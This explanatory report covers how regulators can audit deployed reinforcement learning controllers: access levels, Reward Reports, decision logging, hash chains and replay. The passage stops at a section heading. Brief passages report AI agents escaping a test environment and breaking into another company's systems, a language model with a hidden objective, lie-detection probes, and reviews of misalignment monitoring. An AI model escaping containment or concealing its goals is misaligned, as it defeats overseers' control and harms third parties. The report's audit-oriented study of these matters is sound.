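# What regulators need in order to audit deployed reinforcement learning controllers

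## What is a reinforcement learning controller, and why is it hard to audit?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that raise a numerical score over time. The program learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes in what the system observes and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. When a policy is in use, other software feeds it observations, limits what it may do and carries out the actions it chooses. The policy and that software together make up a controller. Companies use such controllers to pick videos, split up large stock orders and keep legged robots balanced.

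In an external audit, people who neither built nor run a controller examine it against a written standard and produce a finding that outsiders can rely on. The standard might be a statute, a safety norm or a promise the operator made to its users. Auditors have a workable method for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "fraud" and "not fraud". Much of that method does not work for a controller, because a controller operates in a loop in which its actions affect its later inputs.

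### The decision loop

At each step, the controller observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward. Its action partly determines the situation it faces next. The reward is a number computed by the reward function, which the designers write.

Three documented systems run this loop at very different speeds. The first is a YouTube recommender, which Chen, Beutel and colleagues at Google built and described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018). The second is Aiden, an algorithm that buys or sells large blocks of shares for clients of the Canadian bank RBC. The bank's research lab, RBC Borealis, describes it in *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*. The third controls how Spot, a four-legged inspection robot, walks, and Boston Dynamics describes this controller in *Starting on the right foot with reinforcement learning*.

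The usual mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, r, ρ₀, γ). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) lists body height and velocity and joint positions and velocities among the observations for legged robots.

| Symbol | Meaning | Video feed (YouTube) | Order execution (Aiden) | Legged robot (Spot) |
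|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | possible states | the user's history, with page, device and time | order book, time elapsed, shares left to trade, Aiden's own recent behaviour | body, joints and the ground underfoot |
| A | possible actions | any of several million videos | levels of aggressiveness, from doing nothing to trading at once | guidance for the software that moves the legs |
| P(s, a, s′) | probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | how the user reacts | how the market moves, partly in response to the order | physics of the robot and its surroundings |
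| r(s, a) | reward | a score for user activity, zero if nobody clicks | price achieved against the market's average | credit for following commands without falls or bumps |
| ρ₀ | where trajectories start | a blank history | the market when the client's order arrives | a pose on some piece of terrain |

A policy π gives π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. Running it produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁ and so on, and the return of that trajectory is

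G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[G]. The designers choose a discount γ, between 0 and 1, that sets how much future rewards count. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov et al., 2026) models a music feed on public listening data. A like earns 1, hearing a track to the end earns 0.1, and γ is 0.9, so a like ten tracks ahead counts for about 0.35 of a like now, and one fifty tracks ahead for about half a percent. Training therefore gives almost no weight to how the feed changes a listener's habits over the next month. By contrast, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that Meta's ad-bidding system acts every minute with a γ of 0.9998, so a reward a full day later keeps three quarters of its weight. An auditor who wants to know whether a controller takes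 long-run effects into account can start by asking for γ.

### What operators deploy

Rawat collected documented field deployments and found that production systems generally confine the learned part to one component. At the ride-hailing firm DiDi, the learned component estimates long-run value, and an existing matching method still assigns drivers every two seconds. At Meta, training adjusts about two dozen numbers in an existing bidding formula, and the neural networks used for this are never deployed in production. The gains over older methods are typically one or two percent, and almost all the cases come from a few very large firms.

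In YouTube's recommender, for example, the learned policy is one of many candidate generators, programs that each nominate a short list of videos. A separate ranking model scores the pooled list before the user sees anything. The policy condenses a user's history into a vector of numbers, compares it with a vector for each video and turns the results into probabilities. It returns the most likely ones and a few drawn at random from the rest, so that the logs also contain outcomes for less likely videos. The reward adds up user activity over four to ten hours.

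The training method, REINFORCE, makes a logged choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. But older recommenders made the logged choices, so the data overrepresents the videos they favored. Chen and colleagues therefore weighted each choice by π(a | s)/β(a | s), where π is the policy being trained and β is the logging policy, the mixture of recommenders that produced the data. On live users, this nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the top ranks. Watch time did not change significantly, and the number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%. A further correction, which accounted for a page showing many videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85% and lowered videos viewed by 0.16%. These results date from 2018, and Rawat points out that they compare the system with its own previous version, not with a recommender that lacked reinforcement learning.

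Reinforcement learning has been used in live trading, so Rawat's tally is too strict in listing finance only as tests on historical data. *Inside RBC's Aiden project* (WatersTechnology, 2021) reports that Aiden went live in autumn 2020, and a trade press article, *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, reports that it was still trading equities. In *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading*, Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues (2018) report that JPMorgan was already running the second generation of a reinforcement learning engine for placing limit orders, which are offers to trade at a stated price or better.

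Aiden's policy takes in several hundred features, assigns a probability to each level of aggressiveness, and picks one level at random according to those probabilities. A separate program turns that level into limit orders. The reward depends on the market's volume-weighted average price over the whole trading window, so it arrives only when the window closes. RBC trained the policy in a simulated market built from historical data. RBC Borealis describes the design in some detail but reports no measured effect on clients' prices. Taylor, a former member of the lab, says in the talk *Reinforcement Learning* that the features are trade secrets, that RBC kept them out of its patent filings, and that even the researchers knew only some of them.

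Spot used to run dozens of model-predictive controllers at once. Each one predicted the robot's near future under a different pattern of steps, and a scoring rule chose the best one. The learned policy replaces that parallel search, while the older model-based software still does the rest. Boston Dynamics trained the policy in over a million simulations with random stairs, friction and roughness. It then tested the policy on an in-house fleet that runs for more than 2,000 hours a week, and shipped it to customers in a software update. The company reports that Spot now falls less often. Some research robots use a learned policy without model-based software. In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a five-layer network turns gyroscope and joint readings into desired joint positions fifty times a second.

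The network's narrow role gives it fewer ways to do damage, but also makes it harder to audit, because people outside the firm rarely see its output directly. If a harmful video appears on a YouTube page, a different candidate generator may have nominated it, or the ranker may have moved it to the top. Testing the network alone therefore reveals little, so an audit needs to cover the whole controller.

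### Frozen policies and continuing learners

A frozen policy keeps the same weights after release, while a continuing learner's weights change as the operator retrains or updates it in use. The difference is easy to miss from outside because both kinds react to events. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), a post from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, explains why with the example of a thermostat. A thermostat that switches on the furnace when the room cools is responding to its measurements, which the post calls control feedback. This is the only kind of feedback a frozen policy has. A thermostat that revises its own settings based on last winter's temperatures is learning from the results of its past behaviour, which is behavioural feedback.

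Spot's policy is frozen between software updates. During the experiments of Chen and colleagues, YouTube's policy trained continuously on new events with a lag of under 24 hours. Facebook's Horizon platform, which decides whether to send or drop a notification, retrains daily on data that its own decisions generated. It is harder to tell whether Aiden keeps learning after deployment. RBC Borealis' product page, *About Aiden*, describes an algorithm that learns from its experience in the market and adjusts to conditions in real time. That description fits a policy that keeps learning, but it could also loosely describe one that RBC trained once and froze, since Aiden's inputs include live market data.

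An audit finding about a frozen policy can hold until the next release if the policy's environment stays roughly the same. For a controller that keeps learning after deployment, the finding describes the weights on the day of the audit, and the operator may have replaced them by the time the report is published.

### Where the classifier's tests fall short

Reinforcement learning controllers are hard to audit because they lack three properties that make a classifier easier to test. To audit a bank's fraud classifier, for example, an auditor can run it on ten thousand past transactions and count the mistakes. This works because the model's answers don't change the transactions, each mistake is separate from the others, and everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake.

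A reinforcement learning controller's actions change the data it sees later. When Aiden buys, the price moves, and the next observation reflects the purchase. The same thing happens more slowly through training, when logs of past actions become training data. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy simulation of ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old recommender shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. A new policy trained on this log without correction chooses each item in proportion to its worth multiplied by its past exposure. The best and worst items then each receive 10/220 of the recommendations, or 4.5%. Averages that an auditor takes from the same log are skewed in the same way.

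Updates also remove the baseline for comparison. Once YouTube adopted a change, the new version produced the data for the next experiment, and the team could no longer compare later versions with the earlier system. People outside the system also adapt to it. In an example from CHAI, editors write more sensational headlines because a news recommender rewards clicks.

So the log shows what happened under the policy that was running and is silent about the alternatives. Off-policy evaluation can estimate some of them, but it works best with the propensities, the probabilities with which the logging policy chose its actions. YouTube could not log these. Many of the recommenders behind its data lay outside the team's control, and some of them chose deterministically, so the team trained a second network output to estimate the probabilities. (Rawat's closing summary has YouTube recording them,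 but the original paper is plain that it did not.)

Harm can also build up over steps that look harmless one at a time. Rawat simulates a shop that sets a discount for each arriving customer. A discount makes a sale likelier today, but customers judge it against the running average of past discounts, so discounting now weakens demand later. Of six pricing policies, the one designed to maximize immediate profit from each customer came last. It earned 3.61 units per run, about the same as picking discounts at random, while a shop that hardly ever discounts earned 3.95. A reviewer checking each sale separately would have found little to object to. The simulation shows a loss to the shop, but not whether a real recommendation feed does comparable damage to its users over months. CHAI argues that this risk exists but doesn't measure it, and Rawat notes that the YouTube experiments never isolated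 the effect of today's recommendation on tomorrow's user, even as a source of gains.

Reinforcement learning controllers make too many decisions to review one by one. Bacoyannis and colleagues note that a trading agent that reconsiders every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, compared with about 200 moves in a game of Go. They add that a trade that looks bad now may turn out to be excellent by the end of the day. Checking individual steps will therefore raise false alarms as well as miss real problems.

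The reward also makes a controller hard to audit. An agent maximises it "whether it's what you actually wanted or not", as Taylor puts it, and even the operator may be unsure what it wanted. When the YouTube correction raised the number of videos viewed, Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. When the next correction lowered that number and raised watch time, they counted that as an improvement too. Both readings are defensible, but they show how loosely such metrics can track user satisfaction. Facebook's Horizon stores a set of business metrics and computes the reward at training time from weights that Horizon's users supply, so someone can change what the policy is trained to maximise by editing a few numbers. Matveev and colleagues observe that some newer recommenders, such as OneRec, in effect learn to agree with a reward model, the system's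 own ranker, and do not optimise long-term reward at all.

Legal prohibitions also make auditing harder. Bacoyannis and colleagues distinguish actions that are bad because they lead to bad outcomes, which an agent can learn to avoid, from actions that are bad because someone has prohibited them. The agent's history may not reveal a prohibition, so the operator has to build it in as a constraint, and an auditor who reads only the reward function will not find it.

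### Who does the auditing

An auditor may work for the firm, for the state or for neither. A firm that hires an auditor can open its code, logs and staff to them under a confidentiality agreement, which makes this the easiest way to examine a controller in detail. But the client picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, a long-standing weakness of audits in accounting too. A regulator's own inspectors do not depend on the firm's goodwill. Depending on the statute, they can demand records, enter premises and impose penalties, but they have many firms to cover and usually too few specialists. Independent researchers, such as academics, journalists and campaign groups, choose their own questions and publish the answers, but they usually see only what a customer sees, and nobody has to act on their findings. The European Union's Digital Services Act uses all three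 for the largest platforms. It requires yearly audits at the platform's expense, gives the European Commission inspection powers and gives vetted researchers access to data.

What each kind of auditor can examine depends on the controller. A researcher can open a test account on YouTube and buy or borrow a Spot, but cannot tell from a stock exchange's order book which orders came from Aiden. RBC can identify those orders, and so can anyone with the power to make RBC show its records.

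## What must the operator let the auditor see?

If a regulator ordered RBC to open Aiden to an auditor, the bank could comply in several ways. It could let the auditor send invented markets to the algorithm and watch it trade, hand over the file of network weights, or supply the design documents and training code. Each would answer some questions and not others. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

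- Black-box access lets the auditor design inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probability the model gave to each possible output.
- White-box access opens the whole model. The auditor sees its weights, its activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) and its gradients (how far the output would move if an input or a weight changed slightly), and may train it further.
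- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the operator's own tests.

The second kind of access includes the first, and the third includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an operator can give the auditor every weight but no documents, or the reverse.

### Why queries are not enough

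Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model, which was nearly all that outside auditors of the leading AI models had when the paper was written. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so the audit misses unusual failures. Queries can reveal a fault by triggering it, but no finite number of them can prove that there are none. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Queries also don't show whether a behavior comes from the model or from the filters around it.

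These arguments were mostly about language and image models, but they apply more strongly to controllers. If an auditor sorts situations into only ten kinds and follows a controller for twenty steps, there are up to 10²⁰ possible sequences.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much deeper access to a model helps an audit. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied each probe's access to the audited model, number of queries and size. The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups on average. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The quantity being estimated is an average over outputs, so collecting more outputs helps most.

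In the second task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Probes given only the final answers did no better than chance, however many queries they had. They did better when also given the raw score behind each answer, and better still with the hidden layers, probably because the layer nearest the input still carried traces of the swapped-in input. This matters for any audit in which the operator runs the query interface.

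The third task was to detect lies by language models. Probes given 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), slightly better than the 0.90 scored by probes given 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals. But even with full access and all the data, probes that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on averaged only 0.67 on new kinds, so deep access does not protect an auditor against a fault that nobody thought to look for.

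The pattern probably applies to controllers too, though the figures don't, because none of these tasks involved a system that acts over many steps. The reasons for the pattern depend little on the type of model.

In practice, auditors rarely get to choose what they can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that even at the leading AI companies, access beyond queries is very limited and up to the developer.

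### What to ask for

A regulator should name the specific items it wants, because access labels mean different things to different people. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean having a deployed system's logs and configuration but not its weights. Casper and colleagues would class most of that material as "outside-the-box". If a rule demanded "grey-box access", one operator could hand over action probabilities and another could hand over server logs.

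The most basic thing the operator must provide is a query interface. It has to accept whole trajectories, rather than single inputs as a classifier's does, because a controller's action can depend on what came before. Aiden's inputs include its own recent behaviour, and YouTube's policy uses a condensed form of the user's history. The auditor needs to be able to set a starting situation, receive an action, supply the next observation and continue, and also to go back and send the same situation again. The interface should run both the full controller and the policy alone, so that the auditor can see where their actions differ.

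An auditor who sees action probabilities needs far fewer queries than one who sees only the actions. If Aiden randomly chooses the highest level of aggressiveness 1% of the time in some market, an auditor who sees only actions can estimate that share, p, from n repeats with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.1 percentage points after 10,000 repeats, whereas one who sees probabilities can read it from a single query. Sampling is impractical for YouTube, which has several million videos to choose from. The average video has a probability below one in a million, and an auditor would need about three million draws for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million video even once.

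Many training methods also produce a network that estimates value, the cumulative reward expected from a given state. The auditor can compare these estimates with the rewards that followed, and a large gap points to situations where the estimates are poor. An operator may use such a network only in training, as Meta does with the networks behind its ad bidding, so a request for "the deployed system" could fail to cover it.

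An auditor who has the weights can use gradients to search for the smallest change in a sensor reading or an order book that would cause a bad action. Casper and colleagues cite work in which white-box access made attacks on reinforcement learning agents stronger. Many interpretability methods also require the weights.

Much of the useful material lies outside the network. For a policy trained in simulation, the simulator takes the place of training data, and its friction and roughness settings show which floors Spot's policy was never trained on. The auditor also needs the reward code, with the current weight of each term, and any filters and overrides that block or replace the policy's choices, since a legal prohibition may be implemented only in those. If the controller keeps learning after deployment, the auditor also needs the retraining pipeline, which determines what data go in, how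 often, and what tests a new version must pass before release.

The operator must also let the auditor see its past experiments. An operator that compares versions on live users learns about effects that outsiders can't measure, and it has a reason to publish the flattering ones. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the AI company Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's report led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

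### Why the reward and the state come first

If an auditor could have only two documents, they should be the reward function and the definition of the state, because both help specify the task. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from Berkeley, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue that the main risks of a conventional model lie in its outputs, while those of a reinforcement learning system come from how its designers specified the task. A policy can be optimal for the task as specified and still miss the purpose of the whole activity. For example, they point out that Twitter's users presumably do not aim to maximise their time on the site.

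The reward function shows what training pushed the policy towards, and the state definition shows what the policy can respond to. In Rawat's simulated shop, customers compare each discount with the average of past ones. If the designers leave that average out of the state, the policy can't distinguish customers who have come to expect discounts from those who haven't, even if the reward function is sensible. In a blog summary of the white paper, its co-author Nathan Lambert warns that changing the information an agent receives can dramatically change what its reward function means. The state definition also shows whether a policy has direct access to something it shouldn't use, such as a customer's age.

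Both documents can change quickly. The reward weights in Facebook's Horizon, for example, are editable. An auditor therefore needs the dated history of the reward as well as the current version. Operators may guard the state definition closely, as RBC does with Aiden's features.

### A Reward Report for the video feed

The Berkeley white paper proposed that operators document these choices in a Reward Report, and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) developed the format. Operators update the report over time to record what the system optimises, why its designers chose that, and what has changed since. The more familiar model card is a short fact sheet that describes a trained model at one moment. It leaves out the effects of successive updates, the reasons for choosing a learning method, and the evidence that would challenge those reasons.

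The 2018 paper by Chen and colleagues already contains enough to begin a Reward Report for YouTube's recommender:

| What a Reward Report records | What the YouTube paper supplies | What an auditor would still ask |
|---|---|---|
| The objective, and the metrics that judge it | User activity over four to ten hours; watch time and videos viewed | Which result would have stopped the launch? |
| Why the designers chose these states, actions and rewards, and what else they could have chosen | The user's history with page, device and time; several million videos; no reward without a click | Why does the reward stop at ten hours? |
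| Why they chose this learning method, and what evidence would count against it | REINFORCE, with a correction for the choices of older recommenders | How wrong can the estimated propensities be before the correction fails? |
| Which feedback reaches the system | Logs from older recommenders and from the policy itself, with a lag of under 24 hours | Do video makers change what they produce, and does anyone measure it? |
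| When the operator must revise the report | Continuous training on new events | Who can change the reward, and who has to approve it? |

The first row could have made a difference at YouTube. The team saw it as good news when the number of videos viewed rose, and again when it later fell. If the team had written down beforehand whether that metric or watch time mattered more, an auditor could have held the team to that choice.

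The requirement in the last row is awkward for a policy that trains continuously, because nobody would read a new report for every set of weights. It makes more sense to require a revision whenever someone changes the reward, the state or the available actions, or when a metric crosses a preset limit.

A Reward Report is only as good as the information its author has. Gilbert and colleagues wrote their main example, about Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, from outside the company. An operator knows far more but is describing its own work, so an auditor should check its report against the code that computes the reward in training.

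### What the reward does not prove

Correct reward code doesn't show what the policy learned, because that also depends on the data and the training method. In the toy simulation by Chen and colleagues, the reward scored every item correctly, but the uncorrected policy still went wrong because it learned from a skewed log. An auditor who read only the reward function would have missed the problem.

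Two policies can also earn the same reward in training for different reasons. Suppose every slippery floor in a robot's simulator is also rough. A policy that slows down on rough ground and a policy that slows down when its feet slip would score about equally well, and the difference would appear only when the robot walked onto smooth, wet tiles. The auditor can't tell them apart from the reward function, which is the same for both, and has to test the robot on such a floor or find out what inside the network triggers the slowdown.

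Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with a language model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. This is one experiment on a different kind of model, but it suggests that an auditor who doubts the stated reward should ask for more than a query interface.

### Secrecy, security and privacy

Operators have good reasons to resist disclosure. A rival that learned Aiden's features could copy them, or could predict Aiden's orders and trade against them. Trading firms in the United States fought a proposal to give regulators easier access to their source code. But auditors can keep what they see confidential. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, which relies on confidentiality clauses, training in handling sensitive information and legal limits on conflicts of interest. They add that employees may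 be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

Security is a stronger objection to handing over weights, since a thief could use a stolen copy to search for inputs that make a robot fall. The operator could instead keep the weights on its own servers and let the auditor analyze them remotely, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. In one version, the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, then submits the tests to run on the real system. Some harmless-looking outputs, such as weights multiplied by activations, could still let someone reconstruct the model, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. Refusing deep access doesn't remove the risk, because people can extract training data and copy some of a model's abilities through an ordinary query interface.

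The operator can instead let the auditor examine the weights on site. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests giving general auditors only policies and records, while technical evaluators examine weights in a clean room that has no outside network connection and allows no data to leave.

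Even on a visit, auditors can be too restricted to learn much. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

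Viewing histories and other logs raise serious privacy concerns, but the auditor can analyze them on the operator's machines and take away only totals. Privacy is a weak reason to withhold reward code, a list of state variables or an action filter, because these need not contain anyone's personal records.

An auditor may also see evidence that it can't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's, and explained that the company can't publish everything because some information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed a month later. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. However, METR had secured the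 right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Regulators should demand the same right for auditors of controllers, or readers won't know how much of a finding they are taking on trust.

### Matching access to the question

Many audit questions don't require the material that operators most want to protect.

| Audit question | Least access that can answer it | Why less won't do |
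|---|---|---|
| Does the controller break a rule in a given situation? | Black-box, with whole trajectories | Single-step queries miss the effect of earlier steps |
| Does it treat two groups differently on average? | Black-box, with many queries | A few queries give a noisy average |
| How often does the policy choose a rare action? | Grey-box: action probabilities | Sampling could take millions of queries |
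| Did the operator return the policy's real answer? | Grey-box: raw scores and some activations | A swapped answer can look plausible |
| What small change in its inputs would cause the worst action? | White-box, possibly by remote access | Searching by queries is slower and misses more |
| What did training push the policy to maximise, and over what period? | Outside-the-box: reward code, its weights and γ | Different rewards can produce similar behaviour |
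| Can the policy respond directly to a customer's age? | Outside-the-box: the state definition | Queries can't separate age from traits that go with it |
| Did the policy or a filter choose this action? | Outside-the-box: source code and each part's output | The final action looks the same either way |
| Which conditions did training leave out? | Outside-the-box: the simulator or training data | Good behaviour in tests doesn't show what training covered |
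| Did the operator already know about a harm? | Outside-the-box: past experiments and internal tests | Neither queries nor weights show what staff knew |
| What could change after the next update? | Outside-the-box: the retraining pipeline | The current weights describe only the current version |

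## What must be logged, and how can the log be trusted?

An auditor with access to a policy can find out what the controller would do today. But if a client complains about how Aiden handled an order last March, the auditor needs to know what data the algorithm had at each moment, what it chose, and whether anyone stepped in. That information exists only if someone, usually the operator, recorded it at the time.

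### The record of one decision

The table lists the minimum that a log should record for each decision. The entries come from a hypothetical trading algorithm similar to Aiden.

| Field | Example | Audit question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, order and step | 14:03:07.250, order 81, step 412 | What happened first, and which outside records match this decision? |
| Policy version | Policy 7.2, filter 3.1 | Which release was responsible? |
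| Observation as the policy received it | 300 numbers, including shares left to trade | Was the action reasonable on the information the policy had? |
| Actions available | Levels 0 to 3; a rule had blocked level 4 | Did the policy pass up a better option, or was there none? |
| Action the policy chose | Level 3 | Did the policy or the software around it cause the trade? |
| Propensity | 0.12 | How would a different policy have done? |
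| Random seed | 90417 | Does this policy really produce this action? |
| Filter or human override, and the action carried out | A price filter cut level 3 to level 1 | How often did the controller depend on its safeguards? |
| Reward components | Price against the market's average: added at the close; lateness penalty: 0 | Which part of the reward favored this action? |
| Next observation | The 300 numbers at step 413 | What followed from the action? |

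When a reward arrives late, as Aiden's does, the operator should add it as a new entry with the same order number and step number, and leave the old entry unchanged. If the log records each component of the reward separately, the auditor can recompute the total after someone changes the weights. A frozen policy doesn't need a reward to run, so a robot might not compute one in the field. In that case, its log should record the events that the reward function scored in training, such as falls and bumps.

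Regulators should require operators to log each action's propensity, the probability with which the policy chose it. This takes four bytes per decision, and a policy that picks at random has already computed it. Recovering it later is much harder, as YouTube's team found. Methods that estimate how another policy would have performed usually divide by the propensity, so a small error in a small propensity can badly distort the estimate. If the policy always takes its top choice, the log should record a propensity of 1, so that the auditor knows the data contain no alternatives.

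The seed lets an auditor reproduce a random choice and helps to trace causes. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) built a toy process of four random steps in which the second step largely decided the outcome and the first had no effect on it. Mahale scored each step by redrawing it and measuring the average change in the outcome. When every later step also got fresh random draws, the first and second steps both scored −0.50, because rerunning the process from the first step redrew the second one too. When the later steps reused the recorded draws, the first step scored exactly 0 and the second still scored −0.50. However, in about one run in ten the second step also scored 0, because its direct and indirect effects cancelled out.

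### What the policy proposed and what the controller did

Suppose that in some market the invented algorithm's policy chooses level 3 with probability 0.3 and level 1 with probability 0.7, and that the filter turns every level 3 into level 1. The controller then always trades at level 1. If the log holds only the final action, the policy will look more cautious than it is. If the log holds only the policy's proposed action, the auditor will credit level 3 with prices that level 1 achieved. Rawat notes that a causal reading of logged data requires matching each outcome to the action actually taken. Level 1 also has a propensity of 0.7 under the policy but 1 under the whole controller. An auditor needs both actions and the filter's version to work out either propensity.

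If a controller has more than two stages, as YouTube's does, the log needs the output of each one.

The observation needs similar care, because software processes the raw data before the policy receives them. It may rescale numbers, fill a gap with the last known value or drop a late message. If a price reaches the trading algorithm 40 milliseconds after the exchange issued it, a market database will still list the price at the exchange's time. An auditor using that database may conclude that the algorithm ignored a price it had not yet received. Processed data alone can also mislead. If a robot's software classifies a step as flat ground, the log will show flat ground and the policy's action will look sensible. The operator should therefore keep the processed observation for every decision, and the raw data for a sample of decisions and for the minutes around any incident.

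### Storage, sampling and retention

For many controllers the full record is cheap. Take a legged robot whose policy receives 60 four-byte numbers 50 times a second:

60 × 4 × 50 × 3,600 = 43,200,000 bytes, or 43.2 MB an hour.

At that rate, Boston Dynamics' in-house fleet, which runs for more than 2,000 hours a week, would produce about 86 GB of observations a week. The other fields add to this, except the next observation, which is already stored as the observation in the next record. Uncompressed video from one grayscale camera at 640 by 480 pixels and 15 frames a second takes up 16.6 GB an hour, nearly 400 times as much as an hour of these observations.

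A popular feed produces too much data to keep it all for long. If 100 million people each get 200 recommendations a day and each record takes a kilobyte, the log grows by 20 TB a day. Storing a probability for each of the several million available videos would add more than ten megabytes to each record, so the log should hold probabilities only for the videos the user saw.

The operator can keep a sample of the log, but it should sample users rather than individual decisions. If it keeps each decision with a 1% chance, it will keep both decisions in a consecutive pair only once in 10,000 times, and the auditor will have almost no trajectories to study. A 1% sample of users preserves each sampled user's whole history. It can also reveal fairly rare harms. Among 100 million users, a problem that affects one in 100,000 would affect 1,000 people, and about ten of them would be in the sample.

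An operator that knows in advance which users are in the sample could treat those users better than others. One solution is for the operator to keep everything for a week, let the auditor draw the sample, and then delete the rest. The operator should also keep every override, error and complaint, and mark why it kept each record so that the auditor doesn't overestimate how common such events are.

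The European Union's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years, which Mahale points out is twenty times as long. Six months is short for a feed that may change people's habits slowly. A draft European logging standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a more useful rule. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough to identify the harm and trace its cause.

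### Making later changes visible

An operator under investigation may want to edit its log. To make edits visible, engineers use a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. A change to the data changes the fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can find a different record that has the same one. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) applied a hash chain to the training of small reinforcement learning policies:

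h₀ = H(start), hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ∥ recordₜ)

H is the hash function and ∥ means "joined to". A deployed controller could use the same chain as follows:

1. The logging software joins each new record to the previous hash and computes a new hash.
2. Every few minutes, the operator sends the latest hash to an outside timestamping service.
3. The service adds the time, signs the result and returns it.
4. The auditor recomputes the chain from the raw records and compares it with the signed hashes.

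If someone changes level 3 to level 1 in record 412, the hash of that record changes, and so does every hash after it. But the outside service is essential because, as *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges, anyone who controls the storage can edit a record and recompute the whole chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar point about Amazon's cloud logs, whose integrity check relies on trusting Amazon and so fails when Amazon is a party to the dispute. The interval between timestamps also matters. If they are hourly, an operator whose algorithm misbehaves at 14:03 has until 15:00 to rewrite the log.

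*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. A system called Certificate Transparency already uses public append-only logs for the certificates that identify websites. Those logs arrange hashes in a tree. Software hashes the records in pairs, then repeatedly hashes pairs of the resulting hashes until one remains. An auditor can then check one record among a million with about 20 hashes, without seeing the others.

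Hashes can also reduce the amount of personal data in a log. *Mandato* (2026) describes a log that stores the hash of a sensitive value instead of the value itself. The operator can reveal the value later if an auditor needs it. The operator should add a long random number to the value before hashing, because a value such as an age has only about a hundred possibilities and anyone could try them all. If the operator later deletes the value and the random number, the chain still passes its check, but nobody can replay that decision.

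### Replaying a decision

Replay tests whether the recorded policy could have produced the recorded action. The auditor loads the logged policy version, restores any memory it carried over from earlier steps, and supplies the logged observation and seed. The auditor then compares the resulting action and propensity with the recorded ones. The auditor can also run the filter to check whether the final action matches.

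To replay the environment, Liu's verifier restarted a simulator from its recorded seed, applied each recorded action, and required the next state, the reward and the end-of-episode markers to match the log exactly. An auditor can do the same with logs from the simulator used to train Spot's policy. But an auditor can't rerun a real environment, such as last March's stock market, so for a controller in use they can replay the decisions but not the consequences.

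Records that nobody has altered can also fail to match exactly on replay. Liu did not test replay on different hardware, and Mahale warns that fixing the seed is not enough. Servers often process several requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the computer rounds its numbers. If two actions are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change the choice. The auditor should start by replaying decisions that it watched the controller make. If one in 10,000 of those fails to match and one in 100 fails in the March log, the higher failure rate in the March log needs an explanation.

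Hash chains and replay together can show that nobody altered a record after its timestamp and that the policy would have acted as recorded, but they can't show that the record was true. An operator could run the real policy on an invented observation and log the result, and every field would match. The operator could also leave out an embarrassing order before computing the hashes, and the remaining records would still form a valid chain. Liu says that replay can't establish that the recorder was honest, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about outside timestamps, which prove that a record existed but not that its contents were correct.

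### Comparing the log with other people's records

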